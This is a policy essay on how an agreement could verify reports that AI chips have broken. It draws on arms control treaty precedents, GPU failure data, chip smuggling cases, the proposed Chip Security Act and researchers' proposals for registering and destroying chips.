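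The nearest known dispute under START concerned the opposite case, weapons that appeared to have been eliminated but were still counted. In October 2008 Russian inspectors visited the Arizona storage base and found B-52s with their tails and fuselages cut. They concluded that six of the bombers were almost eliminated and a seventh completely eliminated, although the United States had sent no notification. A leaked cable, US Mission Geneva's *JCIC-XXXIII* (2008), records that the matter came up in the standing commission in Geneva the next month. The Americans replied that engineers had made the cuts to study how the aircraft were ageing, and that all the bombers still counted and remained open to inspection. The Russian delegate, Colonel Ryzhkov, did not press the point. He called it "not a very sensitive issue" because the bombers had been eliminated, not created.

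His reply helps explain the record. Governments worry about weapons that may exist outside the count, but the United States was still counting these wrecked bombers. The Russians asked about them anyway, which suggests that they would also have asked about a missing bomber if they had had reason to doubt its loss.

Most of the other queries that became public were small. Russian inspectors found an inert mock-up of a Poseidon missile at a naval museum in Washington. The mock-up had stood there since 1980, and the United States said it had mistakenly left the missile off the list of static displays, according to the State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002). Russia corrected its own New START declaration for March 2014 a few months later, as Russian strategic nuclear forces reported at the time.

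Good faith may explain much of the silence about loss reports. Both sides also had little to gain from inventing accidents. In January 2009 the United States was 402 missiles and bombers below START's limit, and Russia was 786 below. In September 2022 Russia declared 160 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than New START allowed. It was only one warhead below the limit of 1,550, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so falsely reporting a bomber crash would have made room for only one more warhead.

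Faking the loss of a bomber would also have been difficult. The owner would have needed wreckage or a plausible disappearance at sea, and an explanation of what happened to the crew. It would then have had to hide a large aircraft from satellites and from amateur plane-spotters who record tail numbers. The other side could have considerable confidence in these reports without an inspection under the accident rule.

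The less comforting explanation is that disputes were kept secret. A party could have challenged a report in the commission, received an answer and dropped the matter without the public hearing of it. Outsiders know about the exchange over the B-52s only because the cable leaked. The United States was willing to accuse the Soviet Union and Russia publicly of breaking other arms control rules, and the State Department (2020) called their compliance over 35 years "frequently quite problematic". It would probably have publicised a loss report that it could prove was false, but not necessarily one that it only suspected was false.

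The public cases also don't test START's weakest point. All eight involved bombers, whose crashes are hard to hide or fake. A false report would have been easiest to make about a mobile missile, by claiming that it had burned inside a building, but no report of that kind, true or false, is public. Perhaps no such fire happened in START's 15 years. If one did, neither side could publish the notification.

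## How AI chips fail, and why a report of failure is hard to check

Under START, the easiest loss to fake would have been a missile burnt inside a building. AI chips ordinarily fail in similar conditions. They run indoors, they break down often, and usually only the company that runs them sees it happen. Under an agreement that counted chips, reports of broken ones would arrive every day, and most would probably be true.

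### What "broken" means for a chip

The most common AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The industry uses "GPU" to mean an assembly of several parts. A piece of silicon called the die does the calculating, and stacks of fast memory sit beside it in the same sealed package. The manufacturer solders the package to a board with its own power circuits. A typical server holds eight of these boards, along with ordinary processors, network cards and fans.

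A fault in any of these parts can stop a GPU. A burnt-out power circuit leaves the die and memory intact, and a dead network card can stop all eight GPUs without damaging them. An agreement would therefore have to specify which part it counts. The die is the obvious choice, because a workshop can replace a fan or a power circuit but cannot make a new die. At first, though, a holder usually knows only that a GPU has stopped responding.

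Nvidia's driver software gives each kind of fault a numeric code, which points to a remedy. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) sorts the codes that appeared on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs by remedy. After a memory error that the hardware has contained, the operator only has to restart the program. A faulty link between GPUs requires a reset. If a GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning that its server can no longer reach it, the operator reboots the server. This fault looks like a dead chip, but the cause is often a loose connection to the motherboard, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025).

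Even a failure described as "fatal" may not be permanent. *Leto* (2026), which deals with restarting interrupted training, calls a failure fatal if the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement before anyone can use it again. A GPU that only needs a reset may be back in use the same day.

Memory comes closest to having an objective point at which a GPU is beyond repair. Each GPU has spare rows of memory, and the hardware switches to a spare when a row fails permanently. According to Lablup, after eight permanent failures in one section of memory, the hardware flags the GPU for replacement. But a GPU that has run out of spares can often still calculate. On the University of Illinois system studied by Cui and colleagues, the hardware isolated the bad memory in 43 percent of such cases, and the GPU kept working until the next maintenance. As with START's "disabled beyond repair", the decision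 to give up on a GPU was partly a judgment about cost and effort.

The hardest faults to confirm produce wrong answers without any error message. Google estimated that such a fault occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and that finding the cause took between several hours and several days. A dishonest holder could claim such a fault in a healthy chip, and a visitor's afternoon of error-free tests would not disprove the claim.

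### How many chips die

Most published studies count interruptions to training. Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep during training, so one fault can stop them all, and the number of interruptions is a poor measure of the number of dead chips.

The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. Training on 16,384 H100 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Tom's Hardware attributed 148 interruptions to GPU failures and 72 to memory, and calculated that about 9 percent of GPUs would fail each year. *AI's $400-billion problem*, in Gulf News, then presented the 9 percent as Meta's own finding. The calculation counts each of these 220 interruptions as a different GPU failing permanently, although many GPUs work again after a restart or reset.

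More recent studies have the same limitation, with one small exception. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports which parts had to be replaced in a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model.

| Fleet | Period | Faults recorded | Closest figure to a count of dead GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 GPUs at Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | About ten weeks, inferred from the interruption rate | 678 interruptions, 78 percent of them from hardware | 205 interruptions from GPU memory or faulty GPU computation |
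| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 55 days in late 2025 | 17 failure events | One GPU whose replacement the report describes |
| 848 A40s and A100s at Illinois (Cui and colleagues) | 855 days, 2022 to 2024 | 63,253 errors | Six GPUs with uncorrectable memory errors, probably replaced |
| 128 second-hand V100s (*DumpsterCluster*) | One year | 58 incidents | One GPU |

At Illinois, more than half of the 63,253 errors were of one type, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those. One defective chip can therefore look like thousands of failures in the logs. In the second-hand cluster, one of the 128 GPUs died, a rate of 0.8 percent a year, but one failure is too few to support a general figure, and the owners had tested the GPUs before using them.

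If each of the 205 interruptions in Meta's figures had been a different dead GPU, roughly 3 percent of that modern fleet would have died in a year. The true share was probably lower, because restarting or resetting clears many memory faults. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported much higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Those rates presumably cover all the hardware in IBM's servers, not only GPUs.

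The studies also disagree about which part fails most. Memory was the leading cause of failure at Meta, while links between GPUs were the leading cause in Lablup's cluster. At Illinois, memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, excluding errors from the few defective GPUs. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between chips. *Leto* notes that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, perhaps because the H100 has more memory.

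Operators record how often they replace hardware, which is the figure an agreement would need. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks this separately from how often training fails. On a new type of AMD chip, Meta's training-failure rate fell by more than half from its peak as engineers fixed early problems, so a failure rate measured in a chip's first months may be much too high for later years.

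### Chips that disable themselves

Some proposals for governed chips would add another cause of failure, a tamper response. It erases a chip's secret keys, or otherwise disables the chip, when someone opens its casing or probes its circuits. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that work like this.

A chip that had disabled itself might be physically almost perfect. Its holder might have set off the tamper response by accident while changing a cooler, or in a failed attempt to remove a restriction, and the report would read the same in both cases. If the manufacturer could restore the keys, the chip would be out of use only temporarily, and the agreement should keep counting it. If nobody could restore them, the die would be useless, but the board could still supply spare parts. Anyone who found a way round the tamper response would have a working chip that everybody else believed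 no longer worked.

### How a report can be false or become false

The simplest false report is a lie about a working chip that the holder has sold or hidden. Others are honest mistakes. For example, an operator may write off a GPU that has only a loose connection, and a scrap dealer may later get it running. A report can also be true when the holder sends it and become false when someone repairs the chip.

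There is good evidence that broken AI chips go back into use. The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China since 2022, but about a dozen Chinese companies were repairing such chips by July 2025, according to the Reuters story *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month. Their services included diagnosing and repairing boards and GPU memory.

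Both companies spoke anonymously and had a commercial reason to exaggerate. At full capacity they would have handled 8,400 chips a year, which is best read as an upper limit for the two combined. The trade's existence is easier to believe than its size, because the chips were in China, some had run around the clock for years, and Nvidia could not legally service them.

One company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) to repair a GPU, and the other charged about a tenth of the original selling price. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, so the owner has little reason to pay for a repair. A broken GPU that is worthless to a company in Virginia could therefore be well worth repairing in Shenzhen. If New START's allowance for weapons that were too expensive to repair were applied to chips, it would remove from the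 count many chips that somebody else would pay to repair.

Repairers can also combine parts from failed GPUs. If one GPU has a failed die and a sound board, and another has a sound die and a burnt-out board, a skilled workshop may be able to move the package with the sound die onto the sound board. Two GPUs truthfully reported as failed would then yield one working chip. The Reuters story mentions that broken parts are replaced but doesn't say where the replacements come from. Nvidia cannot legally supply them in China, so dead boards are a likely source. CFE's "complete assembly" rule dealt with the equivalent problem for tanks. A rule for chips would have to ensure either that the die itself had failed or that the holder destroyed it.

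The most elaborate alleged deception with AI hardware used fake servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The men are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager there; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

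According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the conspirators set out non-working replicas in warehouses so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would think the real servers were still there. Fortune (2026) reports that there were thousands of replicas. Before a check by the US Commerce Department in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas.

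Most of these details come from the indictment. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due to go on trial on 2 November, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and has denied knowing about the scheme.

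The replicas in this case were supposed to pass for working servers in storage, and an inspector could have exposed them by switching one on. Nobody is accused of reporting chips as broken, but a replica of a broken server would be harder to expose, because nobody expects a broken server to start. The stickers also proved very little, because anyone could remove them with a hair dryer and put them on another server.

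### Chips and missiles compared

By January 2026 the world had AI chips with the combined performance of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, another kind of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If there were 15 million chips in the world and 1 percent died each year, holders would report 150,000 dead chips a year, more than fifty times the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty.

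No government could send a team to watch each of those chips being destroyed. By the estimate given earlier, INF's inspections cost very roughly $134,000 per missile. In 2025 in China, where smuggling raised prices, a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan, or about $52,000 per GPU. At that rate, an inspection would have cost more than twice as much as the chip. Inspections would cost less if holders brought dead chips to a few places in batches, as INF's parties did with missiles.

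A single chip matters much less than a single missile. To hide a cluster as large as the one that trained Llama 3, a holder would have to falsely report about 16,000 chips as failed. An agreement could therefore tolerate some errors as long as it could detect false reporting on that scale.

The treaty model works less well for AI chips mainly because chips are small and hard to see. A mobile missile needs a launcher, a crew and a large shelter, while a GPU module fits in a backpack. START could rely on satellites to watch a crew dig out a silo, but no satellite can see a chip break or tell which chips are inside a building. Satellites can find large data centres, but small hidden clusters are much harder to spot. The Decoder reports an estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents draw over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, a thousand hidden chips would need roughly 0.7 megawatts, about as much as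 many ordinary commercial buildings use.

Because chips fail often, a few false reports would be harder to notice than they were for missiles. A party that reported ten burnt missiles in a year under START would have attracted attention, but ten dead chips would attract none. However, chips fail in large enough numbers to allow a statistical check that was impossible for missiles. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips of a type that normally dies at a rate of 1 percent a year. It should report about 1,000 dead chips, and if they fail independently, chance will seldom move that figure by more than about 60 in either direction. An additional 200 false reports would therefore stand out.

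The check depends on knowing the normal failure rate, which the published figures do not establish. If inspectors knew only that it lay between 1 and 3 percent, the company could hide up to 2,000 working chips a year and stay within the range. Failures are also unevenly distributed. In the cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators kept a server out of training, so an honest company with a bad batch could appear to be cheating. Setting a cap like CFE's 1.5 percent for chips would require a better estimate of the failure rate than anyone has published, probably a separate one for each type and age of chip.

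Private ownership also makes a report of failure harder to check in some ways and easier in others. Under the four treaties, the governments that made the reports also controlled the weapons, the crews and the wrecks. Companies own most AI chips, rent them to customers and resell them across borders. A company might deceive its own government, which would then pass on a false report in good faith. But a government has powers over companies that no treaty party had over its rival. It can search warehouses, demand records, arrest people and offer plea agreements, as the Super Micro case illustrates. Sellers, insurers and manufacturers also hold their own records, and Nvidia can examine GPUs returned under warranty and has no obvious interest in helping the holder lie. These advantages shrink if the government itself wants the chips hidden.

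Chips also lose value far faster than missiles, which helps the treaty model. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), and an old chip can become uneconomical to run when electricity is scarce, because a newer one earns more from the same power. One analyst told Gulf News that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. A chip hidden today would be worth much less by the end of the decade, so an agreement might eventually stop tracking old models.

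It is uncertain how soon chips fall out of use, because scarcity and prohibition keep old ones running. Chinese companies were paying to repair A100s in 2025, five years after their release. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. The V100s in *DumpsterCluster* were older still, and could run a 70-billion-parameter language model. A holder who falsely reported chips broken to get round a ban would have fewer alternatives than an ordinary data centre, and so more reason to keep old chips running.

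## What present laws and proposals require when an AI chip is lost or broken

Most laws that still apply to AI chips after their sale are American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips away from China. They regulate where a chip goes and who uses it, so a broken chip matters under these rules mainly when somebody moves it, replaces it or can no longer show where it is.

### Export licences

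The newest of these controls took effect on 19 November 2026 under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing power. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the bureau receives certain reports.

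Both duties also cover later transfers inside a foreign country. A change of use can require a licence too, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a chip that fails in its rack has not been transferred or put to a new use, so it triggers neither duty.

Breakage could still matter near the threshold for computing power, which equals about 750 Nvidia H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose a data centre gives a Chinese company access to 760 H100s without a licence. If it falsely claims that 20 have broken, it would appear to fall below the threshold, since a broken chip gives nobody access to computing power. An operator could gain a little from falsely reporting breakages, much as a party to New START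 could have gained from falsely reporting the loss of a launcher.

Law firms give different accounts of who must file the reports for exempt American companies. Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter, or on whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipients must report monthly. The difference matters for broken chips because the recipient's staff remove a dead GPU from the server, while the exporter may hear of it only if the customer asks for a repair. A missing chip would show up in a monthly list of the chips a company holds, but not in a list of shipments.

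The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the bureau also expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. These records would help an investigator find out who rented a chip, but not whether it still works.

The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The authorization had let vetted data centres abroad receive chips without a licence for each shipment. A duty to account for broken chips would have fitted naturally among the conditions the data centres accepted in return for easier access.

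If a data centre in Malaysia sells a dead GPU to a local scrap dealer instead of leaving it in the rack, the sale is a transfer within the country, and the rule as written requires a licence. The seller might argue that a broken GPU no longer counts as an advanced chip. That argument would be weak for many GPUs that their owners have written off, because the Chinese repair trade shows that they can be fixed.

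An older part of US export law, the servicing exception known as License Exception RPL, comes closer to the arms control model. It has long let an exporter replace a defective part one for one without a new licence, provided that someone destroys the old part abroad or promptly returns it to the supplier of the replacement. START's rule for weapons disabled beyond repair similarly barred the owner from keeping the item it called broken. But under RPL no official has to watch the destruction, and the exception has restrictions on destinations. The condition also binds only owners who want a replacement, so an owner who reports a chip dead and asks for nothing can keep it.

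### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing a law specifically for tracking AI chips abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared it for the final bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

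Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which one of the bill's sponsors offered to the House defence bill in June, gives a full version of the text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern, such as China. Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism and vary them by region and company. The text has no rule for a chip that stops working, so the outcome would depend on the mechanism used.

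| Mechanism in the June text | How it works | What a dead chip would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Periodic checks at the approved site | Leave an empty slot or a GPU that won't start, for the auditor to interpret |
| Attestation | A trusted company periodically confirms that all its chips are "accounted for" | Count as accounted for if the company can explain where it went |
| Location ping | The chip exchanges signals with a trusted server | Stop answering, as a smuggled chip that someone has unplugged would |
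| Other | Anything Commerce finds reliable enough | Depend on the design |

The attestation option comes closest to covering the end of a chip's life. Commerce could accept an American company's attestation only if the company verifiably certified that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The company would have to carry out or directly supervise any repairs, so a broken GPU sent to an independent workshop in Shenzhen would no longer be "accounted for".

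But the June text does not define "accounted for" or "disposal". A company might shred a dead GPU, sell it to a recycler or put it in a storeroom and believe it had met the condition. START specified how many pieces a missile's canister had to be in. Commerce would have to supply similar detail or leave it to each company.

Under the ping option, a chip may stop answering because of a loose cable, a dead GPU or a theft. The June text allows Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If Commerce uses this power, the holder of a broken chip will have to report a failure to confirm if it cannot fix the problem in that time. The holder would presumably explain that the chip had died, but the text requires no evidence of this, whereas CFE required documents within 90 days.

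Earlier versions of the bill worded the duty differently. The 2025 text, in an excerpt published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required licence holders to report promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had been diverted to another user, or had been tampered with. This would probably have covered a stolen chip, and a chip whose tamper response had gone off because somebody opened it. Read literally, it would also have covered a chip that fell into the sea on its way to an approved customer, because the chip would not have been at the location given in the licence application. It would not have covered a chip that burned out in normal use at the approved site.

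By March 2026, the duty to report a chip depended on whether its security mechanism could still confirm the chip's status, as in the June text. The March version required Commerce to include this duty in its final rule, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June version only permits it, since the final rule "may include" it. If the enacted law follows the June wording, Commerce could lawfully issue a tracking rule that doesn't require anyone to report a chip whose status can no longer be confirmed.

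The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user. Commerce could require designers, sellers, distributors and others in the supply chain to provide the information. This record would be the closest thing in the bill to a treaty database, and if Commerce builds it, someone will have to decide what happens to the entry for a broken chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could later help to verify a treaty. That seems right, since records started when a chip leaves the factory are much harder to dispute than a declaration made years later. START's parties had to begin with declarations and send inspectors to check them.

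Even a complete record would cover only part of what an agreement on AI chips would need. The bill excludes chips inside the United States, so an American company could scrap or hide any number of GPUs in Virginia without affecting its duties under the act. The bill also focuses on diversion to particular countries. If a data centre in Norway hid 500 GPUs in a nearby basement and reported them broken, the chips would still be out of China, but under an agreement that capped a country's chips, finding hidden chips like these would be the main task.

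A rule for broken chips could come later. The June text gives Commerce two years after enactment to assess improved mechanisms, including ways to trace chips "across the product lifecycle". Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. If the president signed the law in December 2026, the rule might come as late as the end of 2030, when many of the chips now in use would be worth little.

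### Conditions set by Nvidia, and a rule in Malaysia

Nvidia has acted faster than Congress. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of GPUs during Bureau of Industry and Security inspections, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

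This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, not a law, and Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce it or what happens to a customer that fails to comply. The software presumably stops reporting on a GPU that no longer responds. Nvidia also handles warranty returns, so it could compare the GPUs that have stopped reporting with the ones customers have sent back. If 300 of a neocloud's GPUs had stopped reporting and it had returned only 40 of them, the other 260 would be unexplained. Nvidia has not so far announced any commitment to make that comparison or to share the result with a government.

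Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Import figures would give the government a starting count but would not show which chips later failed. Power use would be a rough check on large claims. If an operator reported a quarter of its GPUs dead while its electricity bill stayed the same, the government would have a reason to visit. But ten hidden GPUs would use too little power to distinguish from the cooling system's normal variation.

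### Proposals for counting chips

Researchers have published more ambitious schemes than any government has adopted. Most of them focus on proving what working chips have computed and treat broken chips as a side issue. But the harm a false report of breakage could do depends largely on how a scheme counts chips.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the first systems for monitoring AI chips. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that showed how those copies were produced. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the copies matched the records. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock of chips.

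This kind of scheme depends on which list the inspectors sample from. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on the register and has falsely marked 500 of them as dead. If inspectors draw 100 serial numbers from the whole register, they have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one of the 500, and they can ask to see it. If they draw only from the chips marked as working, they will never pick any of the 500. The company's own report would then remove those chips from both the count and the inspection, as an accidental loss did under START.

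In the same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald made a related proposal for export controls. They suggested combining a registry of exported AI chips with inspections to make smuggling to China harder. The United States would keep this registry as the exporting country, whereas START's database relied on rival governments declaring their own holdings. A false breakage report would come from a company, and American officials could use their licensing powers against it.

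Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, surveyed ways to verify agreements between states. They argued that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. This approach suits broken chips well, because inspectors can still examine a chip that can no longer run software.

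MIRI's draft treaty of late 2025 goes much further. It would move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Breakage would be a smaller problem there, since a chip reported broken would still be in a building controlled by monitors, who could watch what left. The harder problem would be losses claimed before the chips arrived. For example, a company that had to hand over 1,000 GPUs could claim that 30 had broken the previous winter. CFE's negotiators faced the same problem for the reduction period, and they capped the losses a state could claim.

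In 2025, Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some rely on security features built into the chips, others on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Only the methods that rely on people are much use for a chip that has stopped working. A technician who knows that supposedly dead GPUs were sold for cash can provide better evidence than a security feature without power. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, also examines how states could verify international AI agreements.

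These schemes need rules for removing a chip from the count, and START, INF and CFE have such rules for weapons. If a registry never removed entries, it would soon list thousands of chips that no longer work, and if owners could delete entries freely, they could easily cheat.

### Objections to a duty to report and account for chips

The industry's main public objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, replied that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the mechanisms. He said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account comes from an MIT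 Technology Review interview, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster has an obvious interest in the claim, but Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence supports his basic point. That decision does not settle whether tracking can withstand an owner who tries to defeat it. Either way, the infeasibility argument is weak against a duty to report dead chips, because the operator already knows which GPUs its staff have removed. A company with 100,000 chips and a failure rate of 1 percent a year would have to report about twenty serial numbers a week.

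Critics who object to the cost of these rules worry about losing customers as much as about paperwork. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising that they had done so. He fears the same result for chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

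Huawei's growth is better evidence about restrictions on sales than about reporting duties, because its Chinese customers could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips. The satellite case is more relevant, since buyers there were avoiding American rules that still applied to the product after it was sold. A cloud company in Jakarta might well prefer a chip it could throw away without telling the US government. How much this would matter depends on the duty, since reporting a serial number is a small nuisance but storing every dead GPU for an inspector could be a serious burden.

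The June text of the Chip Security Act includes a waiver that addresses the competition argument. The Commerce Department could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. An agreement between countries could address the problem more directly by also counting Huawei's chips.

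Companies also have reason to keep lists of dead chips secret, because a list would reveal roughly how many chips a company runs and how reliable they are, which its competitors and Nvidia's would like to know. The June text requires Commerce to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops improved mechanisms. START's parties handled a similar worry by agreeing that neither side could publish notices of accidental losses. Customers' data are less of an obstacle for the GPU, because its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A storage drive in the same server keeps its data, but an inspector doesn't need the drive to examine the GPU.

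The hardest objection concerns access to private data centres. A company might accept visits from its own government's officials but refuse those of a rival, and its customers might leave if foreign inspectors could walk past their servers. The Chip Security Act avoids most of this problem by excluding chips in the United States and by letting trusted companies attest to their own holdings. Attestation can work when a government can prosecute the companies involved, but China and the United States would have little reason to accept an attestation from one of the other's companies that 5,000 GPUs had failed.

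## Producing, examining and destroying a chip reported broken

A government that doesn't believe a rival company's report that 5,000 GPUs failed might still accept the GPUs themselves as evidence. The company can send them to a depot, where inspectors can examine them without walking past customers' servers. This avoids much of the argument about access. START similarly let the owner declare a weapon disabled beyond repair, but required the owner to destroy it.

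Two published proposals apply parts of this idea to AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would count broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts without permission. The draft leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods to an imagined register of chips, and considers a party that falsely reports chips as melted. It suggests posting inspectors and unattended cameras wherever owners destroy chips, though it offers the scheme to show that verification is possible, not as a policy. Neither proposal explains how an inspector would recognise a dead chip, what to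 look for inside it, or how small the pieces should be.

The procedure below fills in those details by drawing on the treaty rules and these two proposals. No government or researcher has put it forward as a whole.

### From the server to the register

| Step | What the holder does | What inspectors can check | Closest treaty precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Sends the GPU's model, identifiers and location | The report against the register | START's notifications |
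| Seal and hold | Puts the GPU in a numbered, tamper-evident bag and keeps it in a declared store | The seals, the store and its cameras | None in the four treaties |
| Identify | Produces the GPU | Whether it is the one in the register | Reading a missile's unique identifier |
| Examine | Hands the GPU over for tests | Whether the die and memory are genuine and present | Measuring a missile; CFE's complete-assembly rule |
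| Destroy | Breaks up the parts that the agreement names | The work itself, or the remains | START's and New START's elimination rules |
| Strike off | Asks for the entry to be closed | The destruction record | Removal from START's database |

START left it unclear when an owner's five-day reporting period began. For a GPU, the period could start when a technician takes it out of service, which a data centre's maintenance system normally records. Many GPUs recover after a reset or a connector repair, so it would make sense to require a report only for those still out of service after, for example, 30 days.

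Some reports will be honest mistakes. If a technician later gets the GPU running, the holder should be able to withdraw the report, since the GPU never left the count. But the holder should have to show it working, because otherwise a dishonest holder could withdraw the report on any chip that inspectors asked to see.

Sealing the GPU takes it out of use even before anyone examines it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not operating. A thousand boxed GPUs would fit in a small room. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The paper also suggests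 that data centres and stores might have to keep every chip for a minimum period after receiving it, so that an operator could not keep claiming that it had just shipped the chip inspectors wanted to see.

A sealed GPU stays on its holder's count, which gives the holder a reason to finish the procedure, but waiting is only a small burden. A company with 100,000 GPUs, 1,000 of which die each year, could clear its store of dead ones every three months and never have more than about 250 on its count, or 0.25% of its fleet. MIRI's draft treaty would add some delay, because owners would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. They could avoid most of this delay by sending batches to the depot on a fixed schedule.

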